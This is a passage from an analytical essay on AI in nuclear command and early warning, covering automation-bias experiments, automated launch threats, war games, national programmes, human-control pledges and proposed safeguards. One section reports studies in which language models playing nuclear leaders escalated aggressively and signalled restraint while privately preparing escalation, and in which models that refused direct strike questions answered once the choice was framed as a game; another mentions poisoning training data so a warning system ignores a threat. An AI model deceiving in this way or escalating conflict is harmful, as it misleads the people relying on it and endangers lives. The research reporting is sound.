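Adding a second person does not necessarily help either. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick found that two-person crews made both kinds of error as often as people working alone, a concern for nuclear forces that rely on pairs of officers to prevent mistakes. Teaching people about automation bias reduced their errors of commission but not their errors of omission. Accountability may do more. *Check the box!*, a study of AI in hiring, cites flight simulations in which making people responsible for their overall performance or accuracy reduced the bias.

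*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a more recent experiment on experts, in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced readers rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced readers, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. Operators might rely even more on a warning system that had worked well for years than these radiologists did on an AI after ten correct suggestions.

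### Knowledge of AI and military training

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) tested whether familiarity with AI leads people to rely on it more sensibly. This familiarity differs from expertise in a task, since reading many mammograms does not teach a doctor how AI fails. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents had 7 or 10 seconds to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile. In most rounds, they then received advice from a supposed AI or human analyst and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

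Horowitz and Kahn scored each person's knowledge, familiarity and experience with AI. In their statistical model, the chance of switching answers after AI advice was 20% at the bottom of this scale, 25% in the middle and 16% at the top. They interpret the curve as a version of the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overrate their understanding. On this view, complete novices avoid AI, beginners trust it too much, and people who know it well rely on it about as much as they should.

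However, the curve measures switching, which is not always a mistake. Respondents got only 53% of their practice rounds right, barely better than guessing, so many had good reason to take advice. The top of the curve is also based on few people, because three-quarters of respondents scored below about 0.31 on a scale whose highest scores were near 0.9. A separate analysis gives more direct evidence that knowledge helps. Among people who had done badly in practice, accuracy in using the advice rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as AI background increased.

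Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, in May 2025. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age from the earlier survey who had attended university. In the easier rounds, where a careful look could settle the answer, cadets switched to a wrong AI answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%, counting trials in which the AI was right as well as those in which it was wrong. When the AI was wrong, a model that adjusts for differences between the groups estimates the rates at 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

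Cadets also appeared to reject correct AI advice in 44.4% of trials, and civilians in 45.1%, but these figures probably overstate how often they did so. The analysis covers 516 cadet trials, close to the number expected if it included every easier round with AI advice (236 cadets × 5 rounds × 4/9 ≈ 524). If it did, a cadet whose initial answer was correct and matched the AI's advice would count as having "rejected" that advice by not switching.

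It is also unclear what protected the cadets. They knew more about AI than the civilians did, but in the statistical model, AI background did not predict errors. This weakens the idea that knowledge prevents errors, although the model tested only for a straight-line relationship and could have missed a curved one. The civilians had answered three years earlier and came from nine countries, so training is not the only difference between the groups. The experiment could also detect only errors of commission, the kind that training had reduced in the flight simulator.

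### Three stages of trust

In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, Horowitz proposes that trust in a new technology passes through three stages. At first, people expect more than the technology can deliver, and automation bias is most likely. Disappointments and accidents then create a trust gap, in which the technology improves but its reputation lags behind. His example is the Union generals in the American Civil War who still preferred muzzle-loading rifles after better breech-loaders had matured. The third stage is calibration, when experience has brought people's expectations into line with what the technology can do.

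Horowitz thinks the early period of overconfidence is the most dangerous for nuclear weapons. A trust gap can also do harm, because officers might ignore software that could have helped them spot a false alarm. But he allows that slightly too much doubt could be a useful safeguard in missile warning. He calls the model notional and notes that some technologies, such as DVD players, never went through a cycle of hype and disappointment.

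The experiments confirm that people can trust machines too much or too little, but they do not establish the order of the stages, because none followed the same users for years as a technology matured. Horowitz and Kahn compared different people at one time, and their curve begins with aversion, whereas the three-stage model begins with overconfidence. Their paper also describes a technology's life cycle that ends differently from the three-stage model, with users becoming overconfident again once the system is mature and effective.

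That ending may be more realistic for a very reliable system. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied. Horowitz told Texas National Security Review that users quickly notice when an algorithm is no better than a coin toss, but find it harder to challenge one that is right nine times out of ten. Calibration also needs feedback. Survey respondents learned after each practice round whether they were right. A warning crew can learn from false alarms, but it has no real attacks to learn from.

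### Threats that launch themselves

An automated launch system might also help a state intimidate its rivals. A nuclear threat against a state that can retaliate is hard to believe, because carrying it out would be close to suicide. One answer, which goes back to the strategist Thomas Schelling, is hand-tying: a leader makes the threat more believable by giving up the freedom to back down, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws away the steering wheel. Handing the launch decision to a computer would do this, but "A Stable Nuclear Future?" doubted that a state could prove it had done so.

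Suppose a rival expects nuclear use with probability *h* if a person decides and *a* if a computer does, and let *q* be the rival's confidence that the automated system is real and switched on. The rival then sees a risk of *h* + *q*(*a* − *h*). If *q* is close to zero, automation adds almost nothing to the threat, even if *a* is much higher than *h*.

Schwartz and Horowitz measured the effect of such threats in three survey experiments in the United Kingdom. Respondents read that Russia had invaded Estonia in 2030 and that President Putin had warned NATO not to use missiles or strike aircraft there. He explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon at NATO targets in the UK and other European countries if NATO used them. In one version Putin would decide whether to launch, and in the other a computer would launch automatically. Respondents in the first two experiments each read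 one version, and the MPs in the third read both. The table shows what changed when a computer controlled the launch.

| | 800 citizens, September 2023 | About 1,060 citizens, February 2024 | 117 MPs, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perceived chance of nuclear use if NATO defies the threat | 12.3 points higher | Higher | No significant change (0.56 points) |
| Willingness to back down | Higher | No significant change | Higher (9 points) |
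| Perceived chance of an accidental launch | Over 13 points higher | Higher | No significant change |

In the first study, 20% of people who read about the automated threat strongly opposed defying it, compared with 10.9% of those who read that Putin would decide. The automated threat was worded strongly, stating that a computer rather than Putin would make the final decision. The second study dropped that sentence. People still found the automated threat more believable, but automation no longer had a clear effect on their willingness to defy the threat.

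The MPs' answers fit the theory least well. Hand-tying is supposed to work by making a threat more believable, but automation made MPs more willing to back down without making them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that MPs may have felt less certain about a computer, which nobody can bargain with, or may have thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. Both explanations are plausible, but the survey tested neither. The evidence is also weaker than the 9-point figure suggests. The difference was only 0.18 points on the full seven-point scale, and the significance tests appear to be one-sided, which makes it easier for a small effect to count as significant.

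All three studies also assume away the objection from 2019. Respondents read that British and American intelligence agencies had confirmed that Putin gave the order and, in the automated version, that the system was on, which sets *q* near 1 in the algebra above. If a rival thought there was only a one-in-four chance that the system was real, the 12.3-point effect would shrink to about 3 points.

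Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, agree that automation would be extremely hard to verify and that states would have a motive to bluff. But they argue that spies might find evidence, that a public announcement would put a leader's reputation at stake, and that a rival might back down without being sure. These arguments are reasonable, but their surveys never varied how sure respondents were, so they cannot show how much a rival could doubt a threat and still back down. Schwartz and Horowitz call the effects "meaningful but modest" and urge NATO countries not to build such systems.

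### War games with people

A war game makes people argue over a decision for hours, rather than give an opinion in a few minutes as a survey does. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports a game with 580 players in 115 teams, including military officers, officials and academics. Each team acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state in two crises over a disputed region. Teams were randomly told that they could hack the enemy's nuclear command system, that their own system was vulnerable, both, or neither.

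In the game, teams that could hack the enemy were a greater danger than the vulnerable teams. They grew overconfident and were more inclined to attack the enemy's nuclear forces. According to Schwartz and Horowitz, between 11% and 21% of the teams with this advantage launched a nuclear attack in one scenario. The vulnerable teams showed no sign of the fearful first strikes that many theorists had expected. They tended instead to delegate launch authority in advance or to rely on automated launch.

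This experiment is better evidence for the central prediction of "A Stable Nuclear Future?" than Perimeter or Poseidon. Teams were randomly assigned to be insecure, so national culture or type of government cannot explain why those teams turned to automation. The support is still limited, because each group had only about 29 teams if the four groups were equal in size, and a weakness in the command network is only one reason a state might doubt its ability to launch a second strike. *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability* argues that the structure of the network also matters, because highly centralised command nodes can create incentives for deliberate escalation.

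### Language models as national leaders

Other researchers have replaced the human players with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Payne (2026) summarises two early examples in *AI Arms and Influence*. Rivera and colleagues (2024) found that several models tended to escalate in simplified conflicts. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models were significantly more aggressive and highly sensitive to how the scenario was framed.

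Payne thought such studies were too simple to show how reputation and learning affect a crisis. In his tournament, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear superpowers through 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, each model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, and chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The options ran from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Occasionally the program replaced a model's choice with a more escalatory one and told only that model that it was an accident.

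The models sometimes signalled restraint while preparing to escalate. In rare cases they chose a strategic nuclear attack. No model gave in or withdrew, and threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Deadlines also changed the results. Against other models, GPT-5.2 won none of its about four games without a deadline and 75% of its about eight games with one. With so few games, these rates are better evidence that framing matters than that the model has a stable character. Newer models have since replaced all three.

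The rules may account for some of the aggression. Every game produced a winner, 86% of them by knockout, so there may have been little reward for a compromise that real leaders would welcome. This problem is more severe in the game in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), where only one side has nuclear weapons and it wins by using them. That study also found that several models refuse to answer a direct question about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine models tested would play when the same choice was a move in an academic game. A model's behavior in a game may therefore be a poor guide to what it would advise an official who asked directly.

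*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) tries to isolate the effect of wording by adding sentences that describe a threat as existential or mention particular nuclear options. It too acknowledges limits on construct validity, or how far a test measures what it is supposed to. Payne considers simulations useful only if researchers calibrate them against known patterns of human reasoning. Games between models also cannot show whether an official would follow a model's escalatory advice, which is the pressing question for nuclear forces that keep a person in charge.

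### From volunteers to crews and leaders

Ordinary people's responses to survey experiments are often a fair guide to how officials respond. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a review by the political scientist Joshua Kertzer of 162 paired experiments, in which elites and the public responded in the same direction more than 98% of the time. But other studies have found relatively large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, and the British MPs differed from the public on whether automation made the threat more believable. Public surveys are therefore less reliable for predicting what a cabinet would do than for predicting how people use a decision aid.

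The experiments differ most from real warning work in how often the machine is wrong and in what way. Advice in the aircraft surveys was wrong as often as it was right, and the aid in the flight simulator failed on 12 events in 100. A nuclear warning officer may serve a whole career without a real attack, in which case every alarm is false. That could teach the officer to doubt alarms, as Petrov did, while long quiet periods could teach the officer to assume that no alarm means no attack. A survey of ten rounds is too short to produce either habit. Researchers could learn more by putting serving crews through long simulated shifts with very few alarms.

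Games come closer to how leaders decide, because players deliberate in groups and can become absorbed in the crisis. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* urges governments to fund more games for this reason. Games are more useful for studying how a change in circumstances alters behaviour than for predicting how often a real leader would launch, because players know that nobody will die.

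Individual judgment is only part of the problem, because standard procedures could instruct personnel to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, as Kahn and colleagues point out. An officer who would question the machine in a survey might then follow it on duty, as Patriot crews followed theirs in Iraq.

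## What nuclear-armed states have done and promised since 2019

If insecure states take the greatest risks with automation, China, Pakistan and North Korea should have gone further than the United States since 2019. Public evidence is a poor test of this because the United States publishes contracts and congressional testimony about its nuclear forces, while its rivals publish very little. Most known programmes would therefore be American even if other countries were automating faster. The kind of automation each state chooses is more informative than the amount.

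### American programmes

One well-documented American project fits the 2019 paper's theory. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) reports that in 2024 the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing machine-learning software for the US Space Force to reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether it is likely to be a missile. Such a filter might occasionally reject a real missile, but the 2019 paper predicted that a state with a secure second strike would accept that risk in return for fewer false alarms.

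Other American work is harder to classify. The Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that adapts commercial technology, plans to combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and look for connections that analysts might miss. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that AI was "now integral" to the command's mission because it helped interpret large streams of data. *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026) quotes this as evidence of a rush to adopt AI. Correll's statement confirms that the command uses AI, but it could refer to anything from routine analysis to nuclear targeting and doesn't establish that AI shapes launch decisions.

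American AI could also make rivals feel less secure. The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* (2026) draws on government documents and contracting records to argue that AI is entering "left of launch" operations, which aim to stop an enemy's missiles before launch through cyberattacks, sabotage or pre-emptive strikes. Such programmes could push an insecure rival towards the automation that the 2019 paper warned about.

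### Russia, China, Pakistan and North Korea

Russia's Perimeter and Poseidon are the most conspicuous systems. But Perimeter dates from the Soviet period, and neither system is evidence of how much AI Russia has since put into its early warning or command network.

Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green adopted Lora Saalman's analysis that Chinese planners fear false negatives more than false positives. This is an outsider's interpretation, not declared policy. It fits the Pentagon's 2024 report on the Chinese military, which said that Beijing was working towards launch on warning for part of its force. That posture reduces the harm from a surprise attack but makes a false alarm more dangerous. However, launch on warning does not require machine learning, and the Pentagon has its own reasons to stress Chinese threats.

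China has also responded to its vulnerability by building more missiles, which requires no automation. Kimball estimates that China has about 550 strategic launchers, including silos that are still empty, while the United States and Russia have fewer than 800 each. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) lists both diversifying nuclear forces and launch on warning as ways a state might preserve its deterrent. If the new missiles make Chinese leaders more confident, the theory implies that those leaders should be less willing to adopt risky automation.

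North Korea is the most suggestive case. Its 2022 law on nuclear forces provides for a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers the command system, as the theory would predict of a weak state that fears decapitation. But the law does not mention software, and "automatically" may only mean that officers have standing orders. The law is also a public threat, which the regime has reason to make whether or not it has built an automated system.

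There is even less evidence about Pakistan. Horowitz suggests in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that it might be tempted to automate, but he infers this from his theory and does not report a Pakistani programme. The visible moves by insecure states therefore concern how quickly they would launch more than how much AI they use. The 2019 prediction covered both, but only the use of AI would show that insecurity leads states to trust immature software.

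### What the pledges cover

Several governments have promised to keep people in control of nuclear weapons, but they have promised control over different things.

| Statement | What people are to control | Form |
|---|---|---|
| US Nuclear Posture Review, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a president's decision to start or end nuclear use | National policy |
| French, British and US working paper, 2022 | All actions critical to informing and carrying out a government's decision on nuclear use | Joint statement of policy |
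| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | Joint political statement |
| UN resolution 80/23, December 2025 | Nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that use AI | Non-binding resolution |
| Russian report, May 2026 | Human judgment is to play "a decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons" | National report |
| Shenzhen talks, US account, November 2026 | Military decisions made by AI, with no autonomy in "major military actions" | Minister's interview |
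| Shenzhen talks, Chinese account, November 2026 | AI in general | State media report of Xi's remarks |

"Informing" is the most important word in the 2022 American review, because it extends human control to the warnings and advice that reach the president. The three-power working paper uses the same word. The three governments wrote the paper for that year's review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), although Kimball places it at a UN committee. Britain separately promised in 2022 to maintain "human political control" of its nuclear weapons however it uses AI.

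The statement that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping made in Lima in 2024 is narrower. It covers only human control over the decision to launch, so China could fully automate its early warning without breaking it. It was still a real concession because China had resisted making any such public declaration, as GZERO Media's *China says no to AI-powered nukes* (2024) reports.

The United States has kept its own pledge of human control over nuclear weapons but has not always sought the same pledge from other countries. The 2023 draft of a US-led declaration on military AI included human control of nuclear weapons, but the published version does not. The sixty countries that Horowitz counts as endorsing the declaration therefore made no nuclear promise by doing so. In 2024 Congress made it US policy that AI must not compromise the need for "positive human actions" in carrying out a president's nuclear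 decisions, which leaves out the advice a president receives before deciding. In its report to the 2026 NPT conference, the United States restored the wider scope by promising a human in the loop for both informing and executing those decisions.

In a national report to the same conference, Russia described human control as its permanent practice. The passage Kimball quotes mentions "technological progress" but not AI, and contains no promise to keep AI out of warning, planning or any other particular task. Russia did not join the French, British and American paper or the Biden–Xi statement. In its report, Russia also promises strict oversight by the country's highest leaders, which is hard to reconcile with Perimeter, a system designed for use when those leaders may be dead.

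The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in nuclear command, *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. According to the United Nations, the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea voted against it, along with Argentina, Burundi and the Central African Republic. China, India and Pakistan abstained. The resolution demands human control and oversight of the whole command system and urges nuclear-armed states to publish policies that put this into practice.

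States could oppose the resolution without opposing human control. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that Britain, France and the United States objected because the text left out AI's potential benefits for nuclear command. Russia thought the nuclear powers should discuss the subject among themselves first, and China abstained for similar reasons. Pakistan complained that the resolution ignored risks outside command systems, and differences in how states manage and disclose information about those systems. The United States distrusted UN regulation of AI more generally. It opposed a companion resolution on military AI as a step towards a "global governance regime", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The votes did not divide states by how secure their arsenals were, since the United States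 and North Korea voted the same way.

The most recent promise, to set up an AI safety channel, is also the vaguest. Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea in October 2025, when China raised AI only as a general topic. In May 2026, CNAS (2026) urged Trump to reaffirm human control and have experts from both governments work out the details. The two leaders agreed to set up the channel in September, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, and met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

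The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that the leaders had agreed that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). *Trump and Xi Agree Humans Must Stay in Control of Military AI* (Faisal, 2026) quotes him ruling out autonomy for "major military actions". A nuclear launch would surely count as one, though his quoted words do not mention nuclear weapons. Being "involved" in a decision is also less than controlling it.

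Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), an official Chinese account, differs. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should ensure that AI "always remains under human control", but presents this as his view, not as a joint commitment, and mentions neither military AI nor nuclear weapons. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. The 2024 statement remains the clearer Chinese promise about nuclear weapons.

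In early December 2026, 75 countries that have no nuclear weapons and are committed to abolishing them called on every nuclear-armed state to ensure human control, according to WGAU's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons* (2026).

### Advice before approval

A president would see a nuclear crisis mostly through other people's summaries. Sensors pick up signals, software and analysts interpret them, and officers draw up options before the president chooses. AI at any of these stages could determine the outcome without launch authority. Suppose a program relies on a doubtful sensor reading to rate an attack as almost certain, and proposes three responses, all nuclear. A president who picks one has formally made the decision, but may never have seen that reading or considered waiting.

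Depp and Scharre asked in 2024 whether American policy would let an officer pass on an algorithm's recommendation to attack, or require someone to examine the data first and reach an independent judgment. The 2022 review does not settle this. Depp and Scharre also doubted that people make good emergency backups, because someone who has watched a machine work properly for hours is unlikely to suddenly notice a fault and take over. The experiments on automation bias give further reason for this doubt.

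Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026) warns that AI could speed up a crisis so much that leaders would have to rely on AI to keep up. They could still reject its advice, but they would have no other assessment to use. SIPRI found broad agreement that people should control nuclear decisions, but states and experts had differing views about human control.

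### The case for AI in warning and planning

Many supporters of nuclear AI do not want it to launch weapons. Robert Peters of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, wants the Pentagon to use AI, including language models, to understand how a conflict might escalate. But in *AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons* (2026), he writes that the risks of taking people out of launch decisions probably outweigh the benefits. Much of the dispute is therefore about how to use AI before a launch decision.

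The case for AI is strongest for narrow technical tasks in early warning. Agahi describes how software could compare the heat from a suspected launch with the heat signatures of known missiles, or spot unusual readings that suggest a broken sensor. Equipment faults have caused several false alarms, so catching them would remove a known danger. Engineers can also test such software against real missile flights and sensor failures. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026) reports that experts at a February 2026 roundtable also saw ways for AI to reduce nuclear risk, but wanted policies to limit the risks of using it in nuclear command.

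AI may be able to recognise a missile, however, but lack the political and military context needed to establish why someone fired it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who once ran the Pentagon's AI centre, has warned that software which merges many sources into one picture may give leaders "false confidence" in that picture. An enemy could also tamper with training data so that a system ignores a particular threat, and nobody might notice until a crisis. Agahi warns against AI assessments that nobody has checked against the underlying intelligence, citing the war against Iran, in which the US military used AI to identify targets, and specifically the February 2026 strike on a school in Minab, which killed more than 150 people.

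Using AI to predict escalation is harder to justify than using it to recognise missiles. Its forecasts, like VRYAN's, would have too few past cases to draw on, and language models in war games were sensitive to framing. A model might still usefully suggest a possibility planners had overlooked, as long as nobody treats its estimate of the odds as a measurement.

Correll's predecessor at Strategic Command said in 2024 that AI could help integrate nuclear and conventional forces. Kimball objects that if the two shared a command network, an enemy who hacked it to win a conventional battle might seem to be attacking the nuclear arsenal. Software written for conventional weapons could also cause a nuclear accident if someone configured it wrongly.

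### Proposed safeguards

The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) argues that governments need agreements that turn the principle of human control into operational safeguards. Depp and Scharre had proposed such safeguards for the United States. Under their proposal, officials would define which actions count as "critical" to a presidential decision, how much raw data an operator must see, and whether a person must help produce an assessment or only check it. The Pentagon would also rule out nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base.

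Under an existing rule, the United States seeks confirmation of a missile attack from two independent kinds of sensor, such as satellites and ground radars. Depp and Scharre ask whether it should also require two AI systems with different algorithms and training data. This idea depends on the systems' errors being independent. Suppose each system raises a false alarm on 1 day in 1,000. If their errors are independent, both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. If a tenth of each system's false alarms come from a shared flaw, both will fail together about once in 10,000 days, a hundred times as often.

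Kimball wants stricter limits. AI that assists early warning would have no physical connection to launch systems, planners would not use AI to choose nuclear targets, and states would report regularly to a group of government experts. These limits would be hard to verify, because no nuclear power is likely to let a rival inspect its command network.

A fail-safe review avoids that difficulty because a government can carry one out alone. It is a comprehensive, independent and periodic check of nuclear weapons and related systems for anything that could lead to accidental, inadvertent or unauthorised use. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants every nuclear-armed state to hold reviews that take AI into account. Earlier reviewers could assume that systems behave largely as designed and that engineers can test them adequately, but AI may undermine both assumptions. Qualified reviewers could be hard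 to find because AI developers generally do not understand nuclear operations and many nuclear operators do not understand advanced AI.

Horowitz's proposed Autonomous Incidents Agreement covers conventional forces, where he sees the larger risk. It would be modeled on the Cold War's Incidents at Sea Agreement and give governments a forum for sharing information about military systems that use machine learning. If a drone strayed into a rival's airspace, the government operating it could use the forum to explain that the software had failed. The rival might not believe this, and the government might not want to admit the weakness. Regular contact before an incident would make the explanation more credible. Horowitz suggests building on existing talks between the United States and China about incidents at sea.

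He also recommends training for everyone who uses AI advice, from early-warning operators to senior policymakers. The evidence for this is mixed, because lessons about automation bias reduced only errors of commission in the flight simulator. Training also cannot give a leader more time. Leaders would have more time if states gave up plans for prompt retaliation, as Kimball proposes, but the most insecure states would then lose the speed they value most.

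### How fast adoption has been

In 2019 Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green expected cautious military bureaucracies to adopt AI slowly in nuclear forces. As far as outsiders can tell, that has been true for launch decisions. Horowitz thinks the difficulty of validating AI for critical systems has been a key obstacle to adoption in the US military.

Scharre and Depp now treat the American side of the problem as less urgent. In 2024 they warned of "creeping automation" and urged Washington to set standards early. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), they report that nuclear AI is "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon, which is focusing on planning, intelligence analysis, operations and office work. Some nuclear work continues, including using AI to protect command networks from hackers. They see modest progress on human control and call China's 2024 commitment a valuable first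 step, but they think much work remains. The slower pace they now describe does not weaken their case for clearer standards.

Scharre and Depp's judgment applies better to nuclear programmes than to the other AI tools that militaries use. The Pentagon has already used AI for intelligence and planning in Iran, and the same tools could inform a nuclear decision without anyone approving a nuclear AI programme. The Defense Innovation Unit's plans for missile warning became public in September 2026, three months after their article. In the Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Shanahan expected AI to enter nuclear command systems within a decade. By then, officers who have relied on AI in conventional wars may be readier to trust it, although success in those wars cannot show how it would perform in a nuclear crisis.
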